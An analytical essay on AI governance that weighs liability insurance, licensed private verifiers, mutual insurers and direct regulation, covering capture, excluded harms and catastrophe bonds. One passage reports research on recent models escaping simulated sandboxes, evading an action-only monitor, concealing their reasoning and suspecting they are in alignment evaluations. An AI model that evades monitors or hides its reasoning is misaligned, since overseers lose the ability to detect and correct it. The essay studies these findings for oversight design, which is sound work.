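No published loss data yet show that AIUC-1 or the ElevenLabs policy has made AI agents safer. The policy was less than ten months old in early December 2026, so if it runs for the usual year, it had not reached its first renewal. Armilla AI, which sells AI liability policies backed by the Lloyd's insurance market, has carried out more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, but these do not show that losses were prevented either.

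Careful companies might be more likely to seek certification, so certified agents could cause fewer losses even if certification itself had no effect. To measure its effect, researchers would need a comparison like the one for Michigan's fuel tanks.

### What can each side find out?

| Kind of information | Insurer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Company records | Applications and audits, as a condition of cover | Reports that the law requires, even from uninsured companies |
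| Tests | Attacks on a finished product, with its actual tools and permissions | Tests of frontier models, sometimes before release |
| Failures | Claims from its own customers | Incidents across an industry, if the law requires reports |
| Threats | Published research and private security companies | The same, plus classified intelligence |

An insurer's main advantage is that it can compare many companies that use AI for similar work, as Kvist said in the interview that TBPN Digest summarised. One bank may see a rare failure once, while an insurer that covers a hundred banks may see it often enough to recognise a pattern. Cyber insurers used questionnaires for much of this work and often missed badly installed safeguards, so AIUC's technical tests are an improvement.

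A government can demand information from companies that would never apply for insurance. Its intelligence agencies may also know that a foreign state is trying to steal a model or use one in an attack. They can't easily share this with an insurer whose staff have no security clearance, and the insurer would not learn it from its past claims.

Governments can also build their own technical expertise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. Its researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed testing environments). Recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The researchers also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what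 their written reasoning shows when asked to.

These findings would help an insurer decide whether a company with a monitoring system deserves a lower premium. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, and recommended that banks rely on records of what the agent did, such as the tools it used and the approvals it received. Those records are probably enough to explain an ordinary mistaken refund. But the British experiments suggest that they may be much less reliable when a capable model is trying to avoid detection.

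AIUC's tests are still needed alongside the institute's work. A government test of a frontier model can't show whether a bank has given an agent built on that model too much access to customer accounts. AIUC likewise writes that assessing the model alone can't establish that a company has properly controlled the finished system. Tests of a bank's refund agent, however, reveal little about whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

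### Developers know more than either

AIUC-1 has two requirements on harm to society, one covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the other covering cyberattacks. The evidence for the first is mainly the results of the model developer's own tests of the model's capabilities in these areas and of the safeguards against them. The second also relies on the developer's tests. A company that builds a customer service agent on another company's model can hardly run these tests itself, but relying on the developer's results means that the certificate adds little independent knowledge about the most dangerous capabilities, and the auditor would probably miss anything the developer missed.

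The same dependence affects less dramatic risks. To prevent copyright violations, AIUC asks companies to document the protections that the model's developer offers, such as a promise to cover customers' legal costs, and accepts that these may be the main safeguard. Relying on the developer makes sense for a small company, but many agents use models from the same few developers, so one developer's mistake could undermine many certificates. AIUC recognises a related danger in its own work, warning that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

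Government testers also depend on developers. The British institute's access to unreleased models has largely depended on voluntary agreements, and a company that lets testers use a model doesn't have to show them how it was trained or which internal warnings its staff ignored. A law can require disclosure, but officials still have to know what to request and how to interpret what they receive. Most of the people who could help officials do this work for developers, and insurers need to hire them too.

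Even generous access to a model may not reveal how it behaves in ordinary use. When the UK institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Insurers' tests have the same problem, and neither insurers nor the institute can solve it just by running more tests.

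The answer depends on the risk. Insurers are better placed to learn about frequent commercial failures of AI agents, if they share claims data and can tell which safeguards each customer used. Governments are better placed to investigate dangerous capabilities in frontier models, because they can use classified information and compel developers to cooperate. They have part of this advantage only if they pass the necessary laws and pay for enough technical staff.

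### Can insurers price what regulators cannot assess?

Supporters of insurance can argue that an insurer doesn't need to understand an AI system as well as a regulator does, because it only has to set a price, not decide whether the system is safe enough to use. AIUC intends its prices to reflect how safe each AI agent is, according to Fortune, so a company would have a reason to make its agents safer even where no official could write a sensible rule.

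But an insurer can set a price partly because it limits what it will pay. Suppose an AI agent that moves money between banks has a 1 percent yearly chance of a serious failure. An insurer with a $10 million policy limit needs about $100,000 a year for claims whether the failure would cost $10 million or $10 billion, so it doesn't have to work out which. A regulator does have to, because other people may bear the remaining $9.99 billion of a $10 billion loss.

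The insurer also has to know the 1 percent figure. For ordinary agents, it could learn a figure like that from several years of claims. It has almost no evidence about catastrophes, so much of the premium is probably a charge for uncertainty. A developer can't reduce that charge by adding a safeguard unless the insurer can judge whether the safeguard works. An insurer that can't judge this can still set a price, but it hasn't solved the problem that the regulator failed to solve.

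Trout argues that even crude premiums are useful because they rise as a company deploys more AI, and this holds even if insurers lack detailed knowledge of safeguards. Suppose an insurer charges 3 percent of the revenue from every AI agent, and every agent causes harm worth about 3 percent of its revenue. Companies will then withdraw the agents whose profits are smaller than the harm they cause, and keep the rest.

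The result is worse when agents differ. Suppose a booking agent earns a profit of 2 percent of revenue before insurance and causes harm worth 0.5 percent, while a payments agent earns 5 percent and causes harm worth 8 percent. If both pay a 3 percent premium, the booking agent loses money and its owner withdraws it, while the payments agent remains profitable and stays in use. The premium reduces AI use and slightly reduces harm, but it removes the only agent whose profit exceeded the harm it caused.

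A government could have the same effect on deployment with a flat tax on AI revenue, without knowing any more than this insurer does. Premiums have the advantage of funding compensation for victims. But if insurance reduces harm mainly through crude pricing, superior expertise is no longer a reason to prefer insurers to a public authority.

The premiums Trout expects would also be small relative to frontier developers' revenue. A premium based on revenue would not rise when a developer used a powerful new model only internally, even though that model could still escape or help an employee carry out an attack.

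## Which is easier for AI companies to capture?

AI companies would probably find it easiest to influence private verifiers that they choose and pay. Insurers have more reason to resist because they may have to pay for the damage if they clear an unsafe company, but this applies mainly to losses they expect to pay soon. A public agency loses no income when a company dislikes its decisions, but it depends on politicians whom companies can lobby and on information that companies hold.

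### How companies influence an agency

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, lists the usual ways companies win over public officials. Companies fund election campaigns, offer regulators jobs, take advantage of agencies that lack the information or expertise to challenge them, and sometimes pay bribes.

It is especially hard to stop staff from moving between agency and industry in AI. Developers employ most of the experts, so an agency that refused to hire from the industry would have few people to choose from. But an official who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to anger it while in office.

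Hadfield writes that most of what governments know about frontier models is what companies have chosen to disclose. She proposes a compulsory register in which developers would describe their most advanced models, the known risks and the tests they had run, with penalties for fraud or omissions. Officials would no longer rely on voluntary disclosure, but they would still be reading each company's account of its own tests.

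A company can bypass an agency's staff by persuading the politicians above them. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of some safety tests, and the Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025. Companies also lobby over the laws that agencies will enforce. The industry complained about the "aggressive auditing regime" in a draft federal law on frontier AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Such complaints may be justified, and a legislator who listens to them isn't necessarily captured. But developers can afford to fight over every clause of a bill that most of the people they might harm will never read.

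An agency has one important protection, which is that a developer can't switch to a gentler one without leaving the country's market.

### How companies influence an insurer

A developer can ask several insurers for quotes. Suppose five of them honestly estimate its claims in an average year, and their estimates range from $6 million to $14 million. The developer will probably buy from the insurer that estimated $6 million. If the true figure is $10 million, the developer's overseer underestimates the danger by 40 percent, even though nobody pressured anyone.

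Some insurers would also deliberately underprice to win business, as Trout expects in a new market. Insurance markets alternate between "soft" periods, when insurers compete hard on price and may care less about prevention, and "hard" periods, when cover is scarce and insurers can demand more of customers. A developer could therefore face lighter checks one year because insurers had capital to spare, even if it had not become any safer.

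Brokers, who find insurance for companies, usually earn a commission when a policy is sold, so they tend to favour insurers that ask few questions. Schwarcz and Wolff found that brokers resisted intrusive checks in cyber insurance.

An insurer can also reduce its claims by making its customer harder to sue. Trout acknowledges that insurers have in some cases encouraged box-ticking or hiding information. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, writes on Hyperdimensional that a developer that discovers a rare danger that is expensive to fix may keep quiet about it, so that it can later tell a court the harm wasn't reasonably foreseeable. An insurer that would pay the damages has the same interest in silence, so the developer doesn't need to capture it.

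Trout expects that even a monopoly insurer that doesn't want the industry's standard raised would bring the most careless developers up to the existing one. He adds that it might accept a gradual rise in standards, because insurers profit when claims fall at a predictable rate.

### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

Under another approach, government would license private verifiers, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), to do the job. Hadfield developed an early version, called regulatory markets, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Government would set the required outcomes. For example, an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Competing verifiers would work out which tests and procedures achieve each outcome, and every developer would have to hire one of these verifiers.

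Hadfield accepts that verifiers would want to please their customers. She regards this partly as an advantage, because it would push them to find cheaper ways of making AI safe. She relies on licensing to prevent leniency, since a verifier that lost its licence would lose all its customers at once. Government could revoke a licence because developers could switch to other verifiers. By contrast, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American securities dealers under a public agency's supervision, has no competitor. Hadfield concludes that private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones, and perhaps harder.

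Ball's version is voluntary. A non-profit verifier would audit a developer once a year, and certification would protect the developer from all tort lawsuits in that state unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which sets out the fuller version, limits the protection to lawsuits over harm from customers' misuse.

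Ball admits that developers might all choose the most lenient verifier. Under his plan, if a verifier lost its licence, its customers would lose their legal protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid a verifier with a bad reputation. He imagines a verifier that secretly excuses one developer from an expensive defence against a known attack. Hackers then steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. The verifier loses its licence, and another developer that did nothing wrong loses its protection too.

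Revoking a verifier's licence might be too harsh a penalty for officials to use. If most of the industry relied on one verifier, revocation would expose all those companies to lawsuits on the same day, and they would lobby against it.

The threat of losing its licence also deters a verifier less when it has few customers. Suppose five developers each pay a verifier $10 million a year, and one will leave unless the verifier passes an unsafe model. Refusing costs the verifier $10 million a year, while agreeing puts all $50 million at risk. The verifier gains from leniency if the chance of losing its licence is below one in five. With two customers, that threshold rises to one in two. A verifier with a single customer would lose its whole income by refusing, so it gains from leniency unless it is certain to lose its licence. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a verifier that specialised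 in them would have few customers.

Officials also have to notice the leniency. Hadfield argues that they can judge outcomes even when they don't know the best way to achieve them. This is reasonable for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare verifiers. But suppose a strict verifier's customers together have a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's customers have a 1 percent chance. The strict verifier has a 95 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the lenient one 90 percent, so officials who looked only at outcomes would probably see no difference between them.

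Officials would have to check the lenient verifier's tests to catch it earlier. Weil objects in AI Frontiers that if government had the expertise to do this, it would have much less reason to outsource the work. He has a point, but spot-checking a few verifiers takes fewer experts than testing every model.

### What legislators have done with the idea

California and dozens of countries want to require AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). No verifiers have started work yet under the main American plans to license them.

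California's SB 813 would have protected developers from tort lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session, according to AI Frontiers. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A legal shield makes this more likely, because a developer that has earned it has less reason to take further precautions.

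Connecticut has gone further. Its legislature first created a pilot scheme in a broad AI law, then replaced it with a similar one in HB 5222, which became Public Act 26-100 on 19 May (FastDemocracy, 2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, according to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The provisions take effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031. Weil expects certification to help companies in court without fully protecting them.

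In Connecticut, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, its own targets and its own policy on conflicts of interest. Under Hadfield's plan, government sets the outcomes, so a verifier can't win business by promising easier ones. Connecticut's officials could still reject a weak proposal, but only if they recognised it as weak.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House, would make the very largest developers hire a licensed verifier. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

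The bill has several defences against capture. A verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. The verifier would have a legal right to the records, staff and systems it needed, and would have to disclose any limit on its access. For a separate set of audits, the bill forbids developers from tying payment to the result. That rules out a bonus for a good report, but by itself it doesn't stop a developer from hiring another auditor after a bad one.

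Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, supports SB 813 because the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. An earlier draft would have shielded verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Such a shield would remove one of the few ways a careless verifier might be held accountable for its mistakes.

### What counts as independent?

The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers certify that they had no conflicts of interest, but it leaves the definition of a conflict to later regulations. A narrow definition could miss important conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has its own independence rules. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's employment check misses people who recently left a developer or have a job offer from one, and that its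 rules allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may soften a report to get access to the developer's next model. The FRONTIER Act's right of access would help, but only for the verifier the developer hired.

Voluntary promises are vaguer still. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside assessments of their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise under very different scrutiny. Her objection is sound, although she runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

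People distrust other ties besides money from AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. An insurer would probably hire from the same small group of evaluators, so it would face the same disputes.

### Does an insurer's own money keep it honest?

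Weil compares licensed verifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage securities could shop around for a favourable rating, so agencies had a reason to give one to win their business. He would replace the verifiers with insurers. An insurer could employ the same technical experts, but they would answer to a company that loses money when they are wrong. Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. It could do both without knowing which AI models are safe.

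Developers would still choose and pay the insurer, so the conflict of interest remains, but leniency would now cost the insurer money. If an insurer overlooks a fault that raises the yearly chance of a $500 million claim by one percentage point, its expected payouts rise by $5 million a year, whereas a verifier would pay nothing. But the insurer still gains by overlooking the fault if the customer brings in more than $5 million a year in profit.

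The insurer's cost also stops growing at the policy limit, however large the disaster. Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. These additions are sensible, but they need officials who can tell a good assessment from a bad one, and Weil hoped government could do without that expertise.

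An insurer also has no financial reason to check for harms that its policy excludes. If the policy doesn't cover biological attacks, the insurer loses no money when a developer's safeguards against them are weak.

An underwriter may also earn bonuses for bringing in premiums and leave the job before a disaster happens. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an underwriter who stays for five years has a 95 percent chance of leaving before it happens. Many liability policies also cover only claims made during the policy year, so an insurer that drops a developer before a claim is made may pay nothing for a danger it missed.

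The 2008 crisis also showed that insurers can misjudge risk even when having their own money at stake gives them a reason to be accurate. The American insurance group AIG had guaranteed mortgage securities, and it was so wrong about them that it needed a government rescue.

Weil's best reply is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large losses. He points to a breach in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weakened safeguards and failed containment contributed to the breach. An insurer that demanded better containment to avoid ordinary claims would also make a catastrophe less likely. This argument is convincing for security and monitoring, but less so for safeguards against biological weapons, which do little to reduce the everyday claims an insurer expects to pay.

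Weil's historical examples also differ from his proposal in that the insurers could criticise a manufacturer without losing a customer. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, which covered buildings, not the companies that made the wiring. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates new models, but they earn their premiums from drivers, not from car makers.

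For AI, the closest equivalent would be an insurer that covers thousands of banks and retailers and rates the models they use. It could give a frontier developer a bad rating without losing its income. An insurer that covered only five frontier developers would find this much harder, unless the law stopped them from switching insurers. Trout's narrow mandate would probably do so by creating a monopoly, but he prefers one that the developers would own.

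### A mutual owned by the companies it polices

A mutual insurer looks like an extreme case of capture, because AI developers would own the body that sets their safety requirements.

Yet Trout notes that mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers successfully acting like regulators. According to Trout and colleagues, America's first fire insurance mutual, founded by Benjamin Franklin in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged its members to build in brick. Members had a stake in one another's houses because a fire next door could spread and they would share the cost of the claim.

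Supporters of an AI mutual can make the same argument. If voting rights are spread evenly, no single developer controls the board, and every member pays for the others' failures. With five equal members, four-fifths of a claim against one careless developer would fall on the other four, so they have a reason to refuse if a member asks for an exemption from a safety rule. Competition needn't prevent such an arrangement. Many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete and could buy ordinary cover (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

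This reply works when one member wants special treatment, but not when all the members want the same thing. In the earlier example, a $100 million safety measure halves a company's 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. If all five members took the measure, they would spend $500 million a year and save about $175 million in their own losses and the mutual's claims. The public would gain $750 million a year after the cost. All five could vote against the measure without anyone having captured the board. Fear of a backlash against the whole industry might change their votes, but only if they expected an accident to cost them far more than the claims.

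Members could also trade favours, with one overlooking another's rushed release this year in return for the same treatment next year. They might agree on standards that are expensive for newcomers but do little for safety.

Trout's main protection against capture is that he would require insurers to have a high financial rating. But rating agencies assess whether an insurer can pay its claims, so a mutual with enough money for a $2 billion claim could earn a high rating while its members risked a $50 billion disaster. Outside directors, or a duty to send inspection reports to government, would address this problem more directly.

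### Insurers as lobbyists

Insurers can influence the law as well as apply their own conditions. Some fear they would lobby to limit AI companies' liability, since this would reduce the claims they pay. Trout replies that lawyers who represent injured people counterbalance insurers' lawyers, and that in many places courts award higher damages against defendants who have insurance.

Trout's strongest evidence is a 2016 study by Yiling Deng and George Zanjani of why American states restricted the right to sue. By his account, they found surprisingly little sign that insurance lobbying had a large influence on the major reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. This counts against the idea that insurers can easily rewrite liability law, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where insurers might lobby alongside some of the world's richest companies.

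Insurers also have mixed interests. A new law that limits damages saves them money on policies they have already sold. But if AI companies could never owe damages, they would have no reason to buy liability insurance. An insurer might therefore prefer predictable liability to low liability.

Insurers sometimes lobby for stricter rules. Trout cites American car insurers, who lobbied for compulsory airbags because airbags reduced the injuries they paid for, while car makers had to install them. An AI insurer that asked Congress to require an expensive safeguard would often be lobbying against the companies that pay its premiums.

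## Which AI harms and companies would insurers fail to reach?

Even an insurer that resists pressure from its customers has a financial reason to police only the losses it might have to pay for. Many AI harms fall outside those losses. A contract may exclude them, they may cost more than insurers can pay, or they may hit thousands of customers on the same day. Others give victims no clear legal claim or appear only years later. Some companies also cover their own losses, so no insurer monitors them.

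### Harms that policies exclude

Insurers have probably covered many AI losses without intending to. Trout reports that brokers expect ordinary business policies to cover most kinds of AI loss seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations, even though few of these policies mention AI. People in the industry call this "silent AI". Courts usually read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so an insurer that doesn't want to pay for AI losses has good reason to exclude them explicitly.

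By early 2026, three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude liabilities from businesses' use of AI tools. Regulators had not yet made a final decision and none of the exclusions was in force, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a commentary on the OECD's website. The commentary favours making good risk management a condition of cover instead.

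The exclusions spread during 2026, but they don't seem to have become standard. The approvals that CSIS cites, for more than 80 percent of insurers' requests, let insurers use the exclusions but don't show how many policies contain them. Trout also cites Verisk's plans to offer exclusions for generative AI. Verisk writes standard wording for American insurers. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. Two months later, Lucas found that exclusions were spreading and that most brokers' clients didn't know what their policies covered.

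These policies already excluded most catastrophes. Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Suppose an AI agent working for a grid operator disconnects the wrong power lines and blacks out a city for a week. An insurer that excludes infrastructure failure pays nothing, so it has no reason to ask how much authority the agent has. Direct regulation reaches this case because American operators of the high-voltage grid must meet federal reliability standards whether or not they are insured. Officials would still have to write standards that suit AI agents.

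### Losses larger than insurers can pay

In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Anthropic's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

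Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits by shareholders, so they are not forecasts. But Anthropic has already had to pay part of a large loss itself, because its insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit. Insurance policies have limits, so Anthropic would have to pay most of a large enough claim under one of these promises.

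OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when it had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times. Semafor treats that figure as disputed and as an upper limit. Even $300 million was only 0.5% of the roughly $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors.

These reports fit Trout's estimates that catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars would cost 6–10 percent of the policy limit in premiums, and that the market would probably fail well above $500 million. Technology companies usually pay 0.3–3 percent of the limit for professional liability cover. Trout's estimates are informed guesses, because they come from private conversations about a product that hardly anyone sells. Insurers negotiating with a real customer might offer more or might refuse.

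His figure of $20 billion for the most that commercial insurers could cover at one company is based instead on the largest policies in other industries. Airlines and nuclear operators buy policies with limits in the low billions. Some companies hold several, but he thinks their total cover never exceeds $20 billion. An AI developer would probably get much less, because insurers know far more about plane crashes than about AI catastrophes.

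The $20 billion figure is less cautious than it might look beside the $1.1 trillion or so in capital that American property and liability insurers have, because the same capital has to support all their other policies. Trout roughly estimates that those policies provide $30–45 trillion of cover in total, which leaves only 2 to 4 cents of capital for each dollar of cover.

| Cover for one AI developer | Amount | Share of a $50 billion disaster |
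|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks in 2025 | Up to $300 million | 0.6 percent |
| Level above which Trout expects the ordinary market to fail | About $500 million | 1 percent |
| Minimum under Trout's narrow mandate | About $2 billion | 4 percent |
| Trout's ceiling for commercial insurance | About $20 billion | 40 percent |

A pandemic caused by a virus that an AI model helped to design could cost trillions of dollars. A safety law can require precautions against such a disaster however large the loss would be, but it can only help to prevent the disaster. The fine under California's SB 53, which is at most $1 million, would not compensate victims.

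### One fault and thousands of claims

Insurers can also run out of money when each loss is small, if many happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 businesses that use AI agents, and each has a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer pays about 50 claims a year, and $75 million is enough in almost every year. If all 5,000 businesses use the same AI model, and claims arise only from a fault in that model that affects them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion about once a century. The average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer needs more than 60 times as much money available.

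EconoFact reports that insurers often doubt they could cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data on past incidents. In this example, better data would not help much, because an insurer that knew the odds exactly would still need the $5 billion.

Insurers protect themselves by limiting what they pay for any one mistake. In an example from Trout, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach, and its customers file 50 lawsuits. The insurer treats the breach as one mistake and pays at most $5 million in total. If each lawsuit costs the company $1 million, it must pay the other $45 million itself.

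Direct regulation can address this kind of failure at the developer. An agency could require the developer to release each new version to a small share of customers first and keep the old version ready in case of trouble. The insurer of the 5,000 businesses can ask them to keep a second supplier, but it can't tell the developer how to release a model because the two have no contract.

### Harms that nobody can sue over

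Trout concedes that insurance largely fails to reach harms that tort law doesn't cover. His example is American newsrooms, many of which have shrunk or closed because of changes in online advertising and social media algorithms. It is hard to say which company wronged whom, and many of the people affected barely notice what they have lost.

AI agents could cause similar harm by interacting with one another. Suppose trading agents from ten developers all sell when prices fall, and together turn a small drop into a crash. Each agent did roughly what its owner wanted, and no investor can prove whose agent caused the damage. Trout thinks courts would be unlikely to hold developers liable for many harms of this kind without significant changes to the law. The developers' insurers would therefore expect few claims and have little reason to demand changes to the agents.

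Direct regulation can reach some harms without a legal claim, but only when officials can identify something a company should do differently. For example, a financial regulator can require exchanges to halt trading during a crash without first proving who started it. A safety rule to protect newsrooms from AI products that draw away their readers would be harder to write, because those products may be working as intended. Subsidies or competition law might protect newsrooms better.

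### Harms that appear years later

Suppose a start-up sells an app that examines photographs of moles, and in 2026 the app wrongly classifies thousands of people's moles as harmless. Some of them learn seven years later that they have cancer. If the start-up's insurance policy covered only claims made in 2026, the insurer pays nothing. An older type of policy, which covers harm from events in the policy year no matter when the claim is made, would still pay.

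But even that older type would do little to make the app safer. By 2033 the insurer can't raise the start-up's premium for 2026, and a deductible has no effect if the start-up has closed. Trout notes that underwriters who expect to have left by then may deliberately underprice such risks.

Direct regulation has an advantage here because an agency can demand evidence before patients use a product. A health regulator could make the start-up test the app on photographs from patients whose later diagnoses are known. That would catch many errors without a seven-year wait. Such a test would work less well for an AI companion that slowly harmed children's development, because no existing records would show how the children who used it turned out.

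### Companies that insure themselves

A large developer can avoid an insurer's inspections by self-insuring, which means paying for losses with its own money. The Decoder reports that OpenAI considered setting aside investors' funds for this purpose after insurers refused to provide comprehensive cover.

An AI company can also buy its cover from a captive insurer, which is an insurer it owns. The premium stays within the corporate group, so a higher premium after a safety failure costs the group nothing. The captive's managers also work for the company they are supposed to judge. Trout adds that captives have to share less information than ordinary insurers, and that a captive has little reason to protect its financial rating because it has no outside customers.

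Large companies often use captives, which are insurers they own, to meet legal insurance requirements such as cover for injured workers. If an AI insurance law accepted captives, a developer could comply without letting an outside underwriter examine its models. Regulators would still require the captive to hold a minimum amount of capital, but only to ensure that it can pay claims. Some outside scrutiny may return if the captive buys reinsurance, since the reinsurer has its own money at risk.

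Self-insurance doesn't necessarily make a company less careful, because a developer that pays all its own losses has no moral hazard. The richest developers can already pay for losses in the tens of billions. But self-insurance removes an outsider's second opinion. If the developer's managers underestimate a danger, its captive insurer probably will too, while an outside insurer might not. A safety statute applies however a developer pays for its losses, although a small developer may fall below the statute's size threshold.

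### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Under the plan in AI Frontiers, a developer would set up a separate legal entity, investors would put money into it, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a specified AI disaster happened, some or all of the investors' money would help pay for the damage. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used catastrophe bonds to insure against earthquakes, according to a report that Trout cites.

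The plan assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money each year. They would want that amount back plus four to six times as much again for taking an uncertain risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, these rates would support $350–500 million of cover. AI Frontiers estimates that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years if more companies took part or the law required them to. But the 2 percent figure is an assumption. The first bonds would also provide no more cover than Trout thinks ordinary insurers might sell, and would pay for at most 1 percent of a $50 billion disaster.

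The bonds are also meant to improve safety, because developers with better scores on an independent index would pay investors less. Even if a good score cut the yearly return from 14 to 10 percent, a developer with $100 million of cover would save only $4 million a year, which is still far too little to justify the $100 million safety measure in the earlier worked example.

Choosing the event that triggers payment is difficult. A court judgment would identify the responsible company fairly accurately, but victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not match the real damage. The bonds could also pay when AI losses across the industry passed a certain total. That would avoid arguments about blame, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless developer's failures.

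If the bond is voluntary, developers and investors can agree between themselves on what triggers a payout. But AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of their licence. Without a public definition of the trigger, a developer could meet that requirement cheaply with a bond that almost never paid out. Legislators would also have to decide which victims to pay first if only $500 million were available for $50 billion of claims.

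### A fee for risks that nobody can insure

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government directly insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers to cover. Developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. Trout prefers this to Weil's plan for punitive damages because near misses may be hard to find, courts would estimate the risks inconsistently, and the US Constitution may limit such awards. With a fee, developers would also know the cost of a risk before training the model.

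Officials would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts would estimate how likely each one is. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and the experts put its chance at 1 in 10,000 for a particular training run, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million. If officials valued the same disaster at $5 trillion, the fee would be $500 million. The survey can't determine what dollar value to put on a disaster or which disasters to include.

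The experts would include the developers themselves, who know most about their models but have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus for choosing answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent of the experts choose "more than 1 in 1,000" when the group predicted 10 percent, those who chose it earn a bonus.

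In theory, respondents who expect most of the others to be honest then do best by being honest themselves. Trout would therefore make sure that most respondents were independent of the developers, and he might ignore a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. But the method rewards an honest opinion even when it is wrong. If most experts overlook the same danger, the fee will be too low, and there are no past AI catastrophes that could expose the error. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

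His sample survey question is about how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. If that were the only question, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for models trained with the same amount. The American government made a similar mistake when it charged nuclear operators a fee for its promise to cover accidents. It based the fee on each plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely didn't lower the fee.

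Trout would use some of the revenue to increase what developers spend on shared safety research. His quadratic financing formula favours projects with many supporters. If one developer gives $4 million to a project, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government raises the total to $16 million. The scheme would need strict rules to stop developers from splitting one contribution among several friendly companies.

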